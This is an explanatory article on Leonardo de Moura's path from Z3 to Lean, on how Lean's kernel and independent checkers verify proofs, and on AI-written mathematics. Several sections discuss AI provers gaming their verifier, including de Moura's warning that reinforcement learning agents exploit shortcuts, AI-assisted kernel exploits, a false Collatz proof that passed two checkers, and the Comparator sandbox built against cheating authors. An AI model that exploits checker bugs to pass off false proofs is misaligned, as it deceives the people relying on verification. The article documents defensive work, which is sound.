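# Leonardo de Moura on Lean and the Formal Verification of AI-Generated Mathematics and Code

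## De Moura's path from Z3 to Lean

Leonardo de Moura is a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, the use of programs to find and check logical arguments. He created Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer checks step by step. He started Lean because of the limitations of Z3, a widely used SMT solver he had built earlier. An SMT solver is a fully automatic program that decides whether a set of logical constraints over numbers, arrays and similar data can all hold at once.

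De Moura took his doctorate at PUC-Rio, a university in Rio de Janeiro, with a thesis on static analysis in compilers (working out facts about a program without running it). *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning* (Gigante, 2026) is an interview with him about his later career. He first worked at the research institute SRI on tools for SAL, a language for modelling protocols, and then on an SMT solver called Yices. In 2006 Microsoft hired him to build a solver of its own, Z3. He worked on Z3 until 2013 and has worked on Lean since, first at Microsoft Research and from 2023 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In October 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) introduced him as a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS and chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the nonprofit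 that develops Lean. Older pages call him a senior principal applied scientist, as did Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* as late as July 2026.

### What Z3 did well

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that can also include arithmetic, arrays and other data.

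Suppose a program reads a non-negative whole number i, sets j to 2i, stops if j is greater than 10, and otherwise reads entry j of an array whose ten entries are numbered 0 to 9. The program reads past the end of the array if four constraints hold together: i ≥ 0, j = 2i, j ≤ 10 and j > 9. The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives i = 5, j = 10, an input that triggers the bug. If the programmer changes the check to stop at j ≥ 10, the third constraint becomes j < 10. No whole number lies between 9 and 10, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means no input can cause the bad read.

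In an interview for The Peterman Pod's *Creator of Lean*, de Moura said people used Z3 to find which inputs, if any, would reach a path with a suspected security hole. De Moura (2025) writes in *Lean* that SAGE, a Microsoft tool that generates test inputs, relied on Z3 and caught thousands of defects. He says this worked because programs and hardware are usually right or wrong for simple reasons, and because testers can limit the search, for instance to the first ten steps of a run.

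### Why proving the absence of bugs was harder

Verification, however, needs statements about all values. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A function goes through a list of integers and keeps a running upper bound. Its specification, the precise statement of what a program must do, is that the number it returns is at least as large as every element. The developer adds a loop invariant, a fact that holds before each round of the loop. Here, the invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element processed so far. A verification tool must then show that each round preserves the invariant, so it uses the solver to search for a counterexample, a round in which the invariant holds before and fails after.

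If a counterexample existed, some element, at position j₀, would exceed the new bound. If the loop had already passed j₀, the old invariant covers that element, and the new bound is no smaller than the old one. If j₀ is the current position, the function has just raised the bound to at least that element. In both cases the element cannot exceed the new bound, so no counterexample exists. The argument is easy, but it depends on applying the invariant to j₀ in particular, out of infinitely many possible instances. Even this toy function produces a query of about 6,000 lines, because the tool adds general facts about lists and other standard constructs.

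Such "for all" statements make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Solvers therefore use heuristics to choose instances. The main heuristic is E-matching, and de Moura and Bjørner (2007) developed fast methods for it in *Efficient E-Matching for SMT Solvers*. Each general statement has a pattern, and when a term in the problem matches the pattern, the solver adds the corresponding instance. The match may use known equalities. In an example from *Quantified Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, 2025), the pattern g(x, c) matches the term g(c, b) once the solver knows that b = c.

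Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show how this can go wrong. Take three assertions:

- f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x
- f(0) > 0
- f(3) < 0

They contradict each other, and applying the first to 0, 1 and 2 proves it. With the pattern f(x), E-matching finds these instances: f(0) triggers the instance for 0, which creates f(1), which triggers the next. Without the third assertion, there would be no contradiction and the chain would run forever, so solvers cap its depth. Terms in the original problem have depth 0, and a term created by an instance is deeper than the term that triggered it. Past the cap, the solver stops and returns "unknown".

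A second general statement could lead straight from f(x) to f(x + 2) and count as three levels deep because it generates many new terms. The solver could then reach f(2) either in two steps of one level each, at depth 2, or in a single step of three levels, at depth 3. Under a cap of 3, it can create the last instance the proof needs in the first case but not in the second. The depth it records depends on the order in which it explores, so it can return "unsatisfiable" or "unknown" for the same problem.

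Users experience this as proof instability. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that swapping "A and B" for "B and A", where both are complicated formulas, can make a proof fail. Evans, Hansen and Shorter, students at St. Olaf College, measured the effect on a large set of queries in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026). They found it significant in all three software domains they examined, and worse for queries that take longer on average. Too many instances cause trouble as well as too few. Reynolds, Tinelli and de Moura noted in *Finding Conflicting Instances of Quantified Formulas in SMT* that solvers often produce so many that the rest of the reasoning slows down.

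This supports de Moura's verdict that Z3 was "never super successful" at proving the absence of bugs, but somewhat less than he suggests. Shah and colleagues point out that tools built on SMT solvers, such as Dafny, Verus and F*, verify large systems in both industry and academia. Some of the instability also looks repairable. Cebeci and colleagues devised a stable way of counting depth, now part of Z3, which cut flips between "unsatisfiable" and "unknown" by 94% on the most unstable queries of a standard benchmark. Timeouts, the other way a proof can break, fell by only 2%. The repair came more than a decade after de Moura had moved on, and it does not address his other complaint, that a user who knows why a program is correct has few ways to pass that knowledge to the solver. Z3 has in effect one proof step, "solve". De Moura says he started Lean because users would come back to him saying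 they knew the proof and asking why Z3 couldn't find it.

### A proof assistant, and a choice of logic

In Lean, the user can supply the argument. A tactic is a command that transforms the current proof goal and helps build the underlying proof. One tactic might rewrite x + 0 as x, and another might split the goal into cases. When automation fails, the user breaks the step into smaller ones. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then accepts or rejects the finished proof, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel itself has a bug. AI agents found some kernel bugs in 2026, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the additional checkers that followed. De Moura also kept using methods behind Z3. E-matching is one of the engines inside grind, a Lean tactic that he and Kim Morrison released in 2025.

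De Moura at first favoured higher-order logic for Lean because it is much easier to implement. In higher-order logic, statements can range over functions and properties as well as numbers, but types cannot mention values. Lean ended up using dependent type theory, in which types can mention values, so a statement can be a type and a proof can be an object of that type.

De Moura gives the example of a record with three fields. The first two are integers, x and y, and the third has the type "x > y", so its value must be a proof that x is greater than y. A programmer can build this record from 5 and 3 by supplying a proof that 5 > 3, but not from 3 and 5, because there is no proof that 3 > 5. Similarly, a function can take x, y and a proof that y is not zero, and a caller without that proof cannot use it.

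Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University and Lean's first user, persuaded de Moura to choose the harder option. Avigad argued that higher-order logic was fine for concrete mathematics but would never attract leading research mathematicians, who treat whole structures as objects. They take a product of two groups as readily as a product of two numbers, then talk about the elements of that product. The integers modulo N show the difficulty because they form a different number system for each N, so their natural type depends on a value. Avigad complained that in a system built on higher-order logic, you can "cry and scream and tear your hair out" and still not get it to apply a general theorem about rings to the integers modulo N.

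De Moura calls himself "completely biased" on this subject. He acknowledges that some people say higher-order logic works for them, with encoding tricks, but says no mathematician he knows agrees. The choice suited mathematicians, who took up Lean in large numbers well before software engineers did.

### Four versions

De Moura began coding Lean in 2013 with Soonho Kong, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. He chose the name because he wanted something smaller and cleaner than Z3. The first version had no inductive datatypes, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one (for example, a natural number is zero or the successor of another natural number). Avigad used it to prove that there are infinitely many primes, but de Moura (2025) calls this version "a piece of crap" in *The Making of Lean* because simple constructions were so painful.

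Lean 2 added the datatypes and was usable, with perhaps thirty users. A conference rejected the first paper about it, and one reviewer asked why anyone needed another proof assistant. Adam Chlipala of MIT made the more useful criticism that Lean lacked a real framework for tactics.

Lean 3, released in January 2017, supplied one. De Moura added a fast evaluator so that Lean could run programs written in Lean. Users could then write their own tactics in the same language as their definitions and proofs, whereas Lean 0.1 had relied on a separate scripting language, Lua. In a 2017 paper, he and his collaborators described this framework for metaprogramming, which means writing programs that work on Lean's own statements and proofs. Outsiders soon began using it. *An Extensible Ad Hoc Interface between Lean and Mathematica* (2017) uses it to connect Lean to a commercial algebra system, and *A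 Novice-Friendly Induction Tactic for Lean* (2020), which reports on building a moderately complex tactic, says the framework "generally works well". De Moura made Lean extensible partly out of necessity, because he was the only person working on it full-time and users who could extend it themselves did not have to wait for him.

The same shortage led him to drop support for homotopy type theory, an alternative foundation for mathematics that some of Lean 2's keenest users depended on. Relations with the growing community were often bad in these years. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics formalized in Lean, moved to its own repository in 2017 amid heated arguments and threats to split off the Lean code as well.

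In 2018 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich started Lean 4 to write Lean in Lean. They worked in private, away from the arguments. To switch over, they had to get the old C++ version and the new one to agree on roughly 100,000 lines of code. They would try to compile the first file, fail, fix the bug and move on to the next. They wrote any proofs the code needed by hand, without Lean's interactive help. Lean 4 first compiled itself in late 2020. The code generator was still in C and C++ until the team replaced the old compiler in 2025, which left only the kernel and the runtime outside Lean (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*).

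Lean 4 also changed the language's syntax and semantics, so existing Lean 3 code would not run on it. This had seemed a minor problem because Mathlib had only about 40,000 lines when the work began, and in the worst case its contributors could have rewritten it. By the time Lean 4 was ready, the library had passed a million lines, and people predicted a split like the one between Python 2 and Python 3, which divided that language's users for years. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at Microsoft, began a translation tool called MathPort. It could not convert Mathlib's custom tactics, so de Moura hired Mario Carneiro and Kim Morrison to port those, and a large group of volunteers joined the wider effort. They finished in July 2023. By May 2026, Mathlib had more than 2.2 million lines and 270,000 theorems, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*.

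### The Lean FRO

While the port was under way, Lean nearly lost its institutional backing. De Moura recounts that OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leadership in August 2022 and that within months everything at the company was about AI. An economic downturn came at the same time, and Microsoft cancelled a post meant for Ullrich. De Moura left in March 2023, joined AWS a few weeks later, and that summer launched the Lean FRO with Ullrich.

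The FRO is a nonprofit under Convergent Research with a five-year mission to improve Lean's speed at scale, usability, documentation and proof automation. It had 20 engineers in May 2026 and releases a new version of Lean about once a month. De Moura works at AWS and does his FRO job in his spare time, according to Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura*.

Donations pay for the work. Lean FRO's listed supporters include the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation and Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. Gerko gave $10 million in 2025, split equally between the FRO and a separate initiative for Mathlib. Companies with a commercial interest in Lean also donate. The AI company Harmonic, whose model depends on Lean to verify its answers, announced a $300,000 donation in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000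 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July 2026 Amazon, de Moura's employer, pledged what it called the largest donation in the FRO's history, though Computer Weekly does not report the amount. Asked why Lean should not just be an AWS project, de Moura answered that its strength lies in contributors from mathematics, computer science and physics building a shared library, and that an independent nonprofit keeps that community growing. The FRO has until August 2028 to become self-sustaining. It is then to become a permanent Lean Foundation, according to de Moura (2025) in *The State of Lean*.

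## How Lean checks a proof, and how far the checker can be trusted

The sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the definition, the statement and a proof can look like this:

```lean
def even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : even m) (hn : even n) :
    even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
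```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers and `Prop` is the type of statements. The first line defines n as even when there is some k with n = 2k. The theorem takes two numbers, m and n, together with a proof `hm` that m is even and a proof `hn` that n is even. It returns a proof that m + n is even.

The lines after `by` are tactics. The `obtain` lines unpack the two hypotheses. Because m is even, they give a number a and a proof `ha` that m = 2a, and likewise b and `hb` for n. The next tactic supplies a + b as the number whose double is m + n, which leaves the goal m + n = 2(a + b). Then `rw` replaces m with 2a, n with 2b and 2(a + b) with 2a + 2b, and the two sides match. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses a proof with the same structure to show that the square of an odd number 2k + 1 is odd, where the number to supply is 2k² + 2k.

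The tactics build a proof term. Tidied up, it is:

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm fun a ha =>
  Exists.elim hn fun b hb =>
  Exists.intro (a + b) eq
```

Here `eq` stands for the proof that `rw` produced, which shows that m + n = 2(a + b). The kernel works out the type of the whole term and compares it with the theorem's statement. `Exists.intro` proves that some k has a property, and it takes a particular number and a proof that this number has the property. Here the property is m + n = 2k and the number is a + b, so `eq` must have the type m + n = 2(a + b). The kernel checks `eq` in the same way, down to the library theorem `Nat.mul_add`, which it has already checked. If the number given were a × b instead, the kernel would reject the term because `eq` would not have the required type, m + n = 2(a × b).

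The kernel can also unfold definitions and calculate while it compares types, so it treats "even (m + n)" and "there is a k with m + n = 2k" as the same statement.

The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a buggy tactic produced the term. De Moura tells audiences, "You only need to trust the small kernel." Readers still have to examine what a theorem states, because the kernel does not check whether its definitions capture what the author meant. According to the Lean Language Reference, the blue double check mark in Lean's editor means the kernel accepted a proof from the definitions and axioms in scope.

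### Automation that has to produce a proof

Few users want to prove equations like m + n = 2(a + b) by hand. The grind tactic can do it by contradiction. It assumes that the two sides differ, then uses m = 2a and n = 2b to reduce that assumption to 2a + 2b ≠ 2a + 2b. Z3 would reason in much the same way, but it usually returns only "unsatisfiable", and the user has to trust the solver. The grind tactic must also assemble its steps into a proof term for the kernel to check. The kernel would reject a faulty proof, so a bug in grind can only waste the user's time.

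When the search fails, the user can still step in. In a talk, de Moura quotes Jonathan Protzenko of Google, who calls grind "SMT-like" and says such proofs "occupy a sweet spot" between automation and interactive work.

The bv_decide tactic requires more trust. It proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, such as that doubling a 32-bit number has the same effect as shifting its bits one place to the left. It turns the negation of the goal into a formula about individual bits and passes it to an external SAT solver. If the formula has no solution, the solver returns a certificate, a list of small deductions that ends in a contradiction. A Lean program checks the certificate, and a Lean theorem guarantees that this program accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. So the user doesn't have to trust the SAT solver.

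But certificates can be very long, and the kernel runs programs slowly. Lean therefore compiles the certificate checker to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom. Anyone who relies on a bv_decide proof also relies on Lean's compiler.

### Authors who might cheat

A Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it. This makes custom tactics possible, but it also means that a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel can get a false theorem accepted even if the kernel has no bugs. De Moura worries about this because AI provers are trained with rewards for success. In his May 2026 slides, he described the kernel as "AI safety infrastructure" and warned that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut".

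The Lean FRO's answer is a tool called Comparator. The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. The proof's author, who may be an AI, supplies a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the proof term and then works only with the export. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool confirms that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that the proof uses only axioms the user permits, and that the kernel accepts it. The sample configuration permits three standard axioms, so Comparator would reject a `bv_decide` proof under it.

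Comparator can accept a useless solution if the challenge is badly posed. Suppose the user wants to know whether a conjecture P is true, and asks for a statement Q, hoping for "true" or "false", together with a proof that P holds exactly when Q does. A solver can answer with P itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator's documentation therefore says that someone, possibly a human, must look at every solution of this kind. Someone also has to run the checks, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that nobody has yet done so systematically for many AI-written proofs, including a large batch OpenAI released in October.

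### De Moura's case for many checkers

Even with a perfect sandbox, a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In his March 2026 essay *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura argued that a checker for Lean's logic can fit in under 5,000 lines, so several teams can each write their own. Lean exports complete proof terms that each of these checkers can recheck, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

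His best evidence was from 2022, when nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, caught an arithmetic bug in Lean's kernel. He also pointed to seven bugs that people had found with AI's help in Rocq, a rival proof assistant. If AI makes such bugs easy to find, running a second checker becomes more valuable.

Mario Carneiro had made a related case for independent checkers in *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a checker he wrote in Lean. He argued that ordinary testing does little to catch soundness bugs, because they tend to occur in places the developer never thought about. A second developer may think of those places, but may also miss them if they copy the first one's design. This limitation applies to Carneiro's own checker, lean4lean, which he derived directly from the official C++ kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent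 implementation".

### July and August 2026

On 22 July the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it, so people who checked proofs with Comparator were safe.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. From 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

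It was wrong, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that is never true and from which anything follows. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the failure to a missing type check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. These are datatypes that appear inside another type in their own definitions, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. In certain definitions the kernel never checked one argument. Lean's normal front end does check it, so nobody would have run into the bug by accident.

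nanoda did make that check. But the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and lacked an unrelated check, on expressions that pick out one field of a record. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. The false proof got past each program through a different gap. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Comparator offered no protection on its own, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because the bad term survived export. lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel it was ported from.

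De Moura concluded that "checking with an independent kernel still works", since the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. He stressed that the fault was in the code, not in Lean's logic. He is right about accidental errors, because two separate programs will rarely fail on the same proof written in good faith. Deliberately fooling both is easier, since an attacker can find one bug in each checker and write a single proof that exploits both. Each extra checker adds to the attacker's work, but AI makes each bug easier to find.

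A case in August was worse for his argument. The kernel's test for whether a term is a proposition could give the wrong answer when a calculation got stuck, and nanoda, though written separately, made the same kind of mistake and accepted the resulting bogus proof too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that the developers believed lean4lean, the port, did not have the bug.

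Another August bug was in the kernel, which stored the results of earlier comparisons between terms. The answer to a new comparison could depend on the order of the old ones. Daniel Selsam, who had started the MathPort translation tool and now works at OpenAI, used the company's internal models to find the bug. An OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits, and nanoda rejected both. The same release also fixed bugs in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program.

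All this shows that AI can find holes in proof checkers, but it is weaker evidence for de Moura's warning about agents that cheat on their own initiative. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Breitner works on Lean at the FRO, so he has a stake in the matter, but he was also close to the events.

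### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the trouble lies in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that a proof assistant doesn't need to store proof terms. He prefers the approach Robin Milner devised about half a century ago. Milner made theorems a protected data type, and only functions that carry out the rules of inference can create a value of that type. Every theorem must therefore have come from the rules, so the system can discard each proof once it has run.

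Paulson compares storing proof terms for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. In the Collatz case, the second checker failed too. He adds that the systems with proof terms also seem to be the ones that put everything into the kernel. Lean's kernel takes inductive types as basic and generates the rules for reasoning about them, whereas in Isabelle, code outside the kernel constructs datatypes from simpler notions and has to prove those rules. Paulson says he isn't gloating and notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

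De Moura's 2022 example is a case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, though Paulson writes that he knows of none. Three weeks after Paulson's post, the Lean developers reported that nanoda had rejected Selsam's exploits. Stored proof terms also let a sceptic recheck a theorem without running any of the author's code, which matters more when the author is an AI.

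His complaint about the size of the kernel is better supported. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, the kind of code that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. The repair work also borrowed from his side of the debate.

### Simpler logic and verified checkers

On 30 July, the day Paulson published, Breitner began an experiment by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a version of nanoda that would justify every step within a small proof system in Milner's style. The new version eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up.

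One part of it survived as Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, which constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and proves the rules that the kernel would otherwise generate. The tool also rejected both of Selsam's exploits. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic that the official kernel implements, to make checkers easier to write and verify.

The number of checkers has grown quickly. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs checkers on valid and invalid test proofs, had five in February 2026, as Breitner (2026), in *Kernel Arena Update*, reported at the time. By early December it had 36, including one in COBOL and one in TeX, the typesetting language. These are the scores of four of them in the Lean Kernel Arena's late November round:

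| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | 97 | 150 |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 |
| con-leche | 94 | 144 |

nanoda and con-leche gave no wrong answers; they declined or failed to finish the remaining tests. lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs, which is a nuisance but does not let anything false through. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof. The total also overstates the diversity, because several entries are variants or translations of one another. And a perfect score shows only that a checker avoids the mistakes someone has thought to test for.

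A checker can itself be proved correct, and Carneiro has worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean. When the Collatz bug appeared, the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura says Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part. Breitner finished first with a different checker, con-leche. Claude wrote both the checker, in Lean, and the proof that it is consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner.

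The proof gives each Lean type a meaning as a set, and each term a meaning as an element of its type's set. The type False becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be an element of the empty set, which has no elements. This rules out programming mistakes like the missing type check without slowing con-leche, which checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. In November the Lean community used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

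Several assumptions remain:

- **The set theory behind the model is consistent.** Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- **The official kernel was right to accept con-leche's proof.** A soundness bug there could in principle have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. The Arena uses con-leche as a test case, and nanoda accepts it as well, so the official kernel is not the only program to have checked it.
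- **Lean's compiler and runtime turn con-leche into a faithful program.** The proof is about the source code. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a separate language with its own compiler, and then proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions.
- **The operating system and the hardware work.** No proof about the checker covers the machine it runs on.

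Since version 4.35, Lean has shipped with the checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them as well as the official kernel. The main practical obstacle to rechecking proofs is now their size. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million and one recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the present method, which exports a whole development and rechecks it from scratch, does not scale to projects that large. The FRO is working on compact binary exports and on checkers that can recheck just the parts that have changed.

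## Machine-checked proofs as a reason to trust AI mathematics

Mathematicians usually trust a new proof because referees have read it. But referees miss errors and cannot keep up with AI systems that write proofs in hours. De Moura argues that once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, people only need to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the intended theorem.

In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, a February 2026 essay, de Moura calls this reading "the human contract". He thinks a verified proof is worth very little to someone who can't read its statement. An AI's plain-English summary is no substitute, because it could introduce a mistake at the one point the kernel cannot check. Relying on such summaries would also help anyone trying to pass off a minor result as a famous one. But he is just as firm that AI mathematics needs the kernel. On a slide about an Erdős prize problem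 for which ChatGPT wrote the Lean proof, he wrote that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics.

### Proving as a game

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, once told de Moura, "You have written my favorite computer game." Lean displays the goals still to be proved, and a person or an AI system plays by applying tactics to them.

One example de Moura uses in talks is the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The starting goal is 2 · sum(n) = n(n + 1). The AI chooses the tactic `induction`, and Lean returns two new goals: the case of 0, and the case of n + 1 with the formula for n as a hypothesis. Simplifying closes the first, since both sides are 0. In the second, unfolding the definition of the sum turns the left side into 2(n + 1) + 2 · sum(n). The hypothesis turns that into 2(n + 1) + n(n + 1), which equals the right side, (n + 1)(n + 2).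 No goals remain, and the AI gets its reward. If the AI had picked a tactic that didn't apply, Lean would have returned an error message and the AI could have tried something else.

In reinforcement learning, the AI makes many proof attempts, and training makes the moves from successful ones more likely. Lean checks whether each attempt succeeds, so nobody has to grade them. Better tactics also help, because when the grind tactic closes a goal in one move instead of fifty, the AI has far fewer sequences to search.

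### AlphaProof and the Olympiad

In 2019 de Moura, Buzzard, Daniel Selsam and several others proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top contest for school students. The AI would receive each problem in Lean and have to return a proof that Lean accepted. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that a few years ago everybody thought a gold medal was impossible.

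Google DeepMind came close in 2024 with AlphaProof. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran led the work, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). They and their colleagues described the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). A language model translated problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof millions of statements to practise proving. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still learn from proving a statement that differed from the original problem. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem and trained on them before returning to the original.

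For the contest, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including Problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved, as Spivack notes in *The Age of the Navigator*. A separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. But they took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. De Moura called the result "a big surprise".

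By February 2026 de Moura had gone much further, wrongly claiming in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that every major AI system to reach medal level at the Olympiad had used Lean. Two of the 2025 medal-level systems did use it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reported that Harmonic published formal proofs for five of the six problems and that ByteDance reached silver level with four. But Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, which scored 35 out of 42, and an experimental OpenAI model both reached gold level that year with answers written in ordinary language. The OpenAI model had no tools or internet access, according to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

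De Moura soon narrowed the claim, and his May slides said that every medal-level system "with formal proofs" uses Lean. This is accurate, but it only shows that Lean beat other proof assistants. The 2025 results show that AI can find hard proofs without a proof assistant. However, people had to read and grade those answers, which is feasible for six problems and much less so for hundreds of research papers.

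### Why mathematicians came first

AI systems that do use Lean depend heavily on Mathlib. Nobody can state a problem about real numbers in Lean until someone has defined the real numbers, and Mathlib supplies such definitions, along with theorems to cite and proofs to learn from. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts over 100,000 definitions in the library. De Moura describes Mathlib as the dataset that every AI system for mathematics trains on. He also sees a feedback loop in which compact proofs train better AI, which makes the library more useful and attracts more contributors.

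Mathematicians had built most of this library before AI was much help to them. One project that attracted them was the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had spent much of 2019 "almost getting crazy" over the proof of a theorem in his theory of liquid vector spaces. According to IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, neither he nor the reviewers could be sure the proof was right. In December 2020 he publicly asked for it to be checked by computer.

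Johan Commelin led the team that confirmed the theorem. They made only minor corrections and even simplified the proof, although de Moura says they didn't fully understand it. Lean's display of the remaining goals guided them from step to step. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

The project also showed that people who had never met could work together on a proof. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, de Moura compares the lead mathematician to a program manager who sets out the architecture while others fill the holes in the proof. Nobody has to trust the person who fills a hole, because Lean checks the result. The same reasoning later applied to holes filled by AI.

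Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields medallist, came to Lean after Scholze's project. De Moura recalls that Tao said after his first formal proof that he probably wouldn't do another, but started one a week later. Lean then exposed a mistake in one of Tao's own papers. A step needed n − 3 to be positive, but he had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper. On another project, a new paper improved a constant from 12 to 11. Tao's group changed the number in the main theorem and recompiled, and about 90% of the code still worked. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes the wider attraction of being able to split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together knowing that each one is correct.

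### From a million lines to 17 million

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In 2026 OpenAI used AI to disprove this, at first with a proof in ordinary language. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO then posted the formal version as a challenge on Lean Eval, Lean's public leaderboard, where Comparator checks the solutions. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI submitted a solution with a million lines of Lean. De Moura had expected the formalization to take experts months by hand. He recalls that it arrived about a month after the original proof and within two weeks of the challenge.

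Hales led an earlier formalization, of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. It took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 took 11 days. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since AI-written proofs can be very wordy. An AI formalization of sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 when its makers pruned it.

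On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). OpenAI said its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours. Buzzard writes on his blog Xena that around 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This fits de Moura's argument, though three cases are too few for a real comparison.

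*Calabi-Yau at 50* describes trust in mathematics as "migrating from the referee to the Lean compiler". Some mathematicians already insist on Lean proofs. One, quoted on the link blog skybrian, received a 12-page PDF with a counterexample that an AI had found. The mathematician refused to read "AI-generated informal mathematics" and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later.

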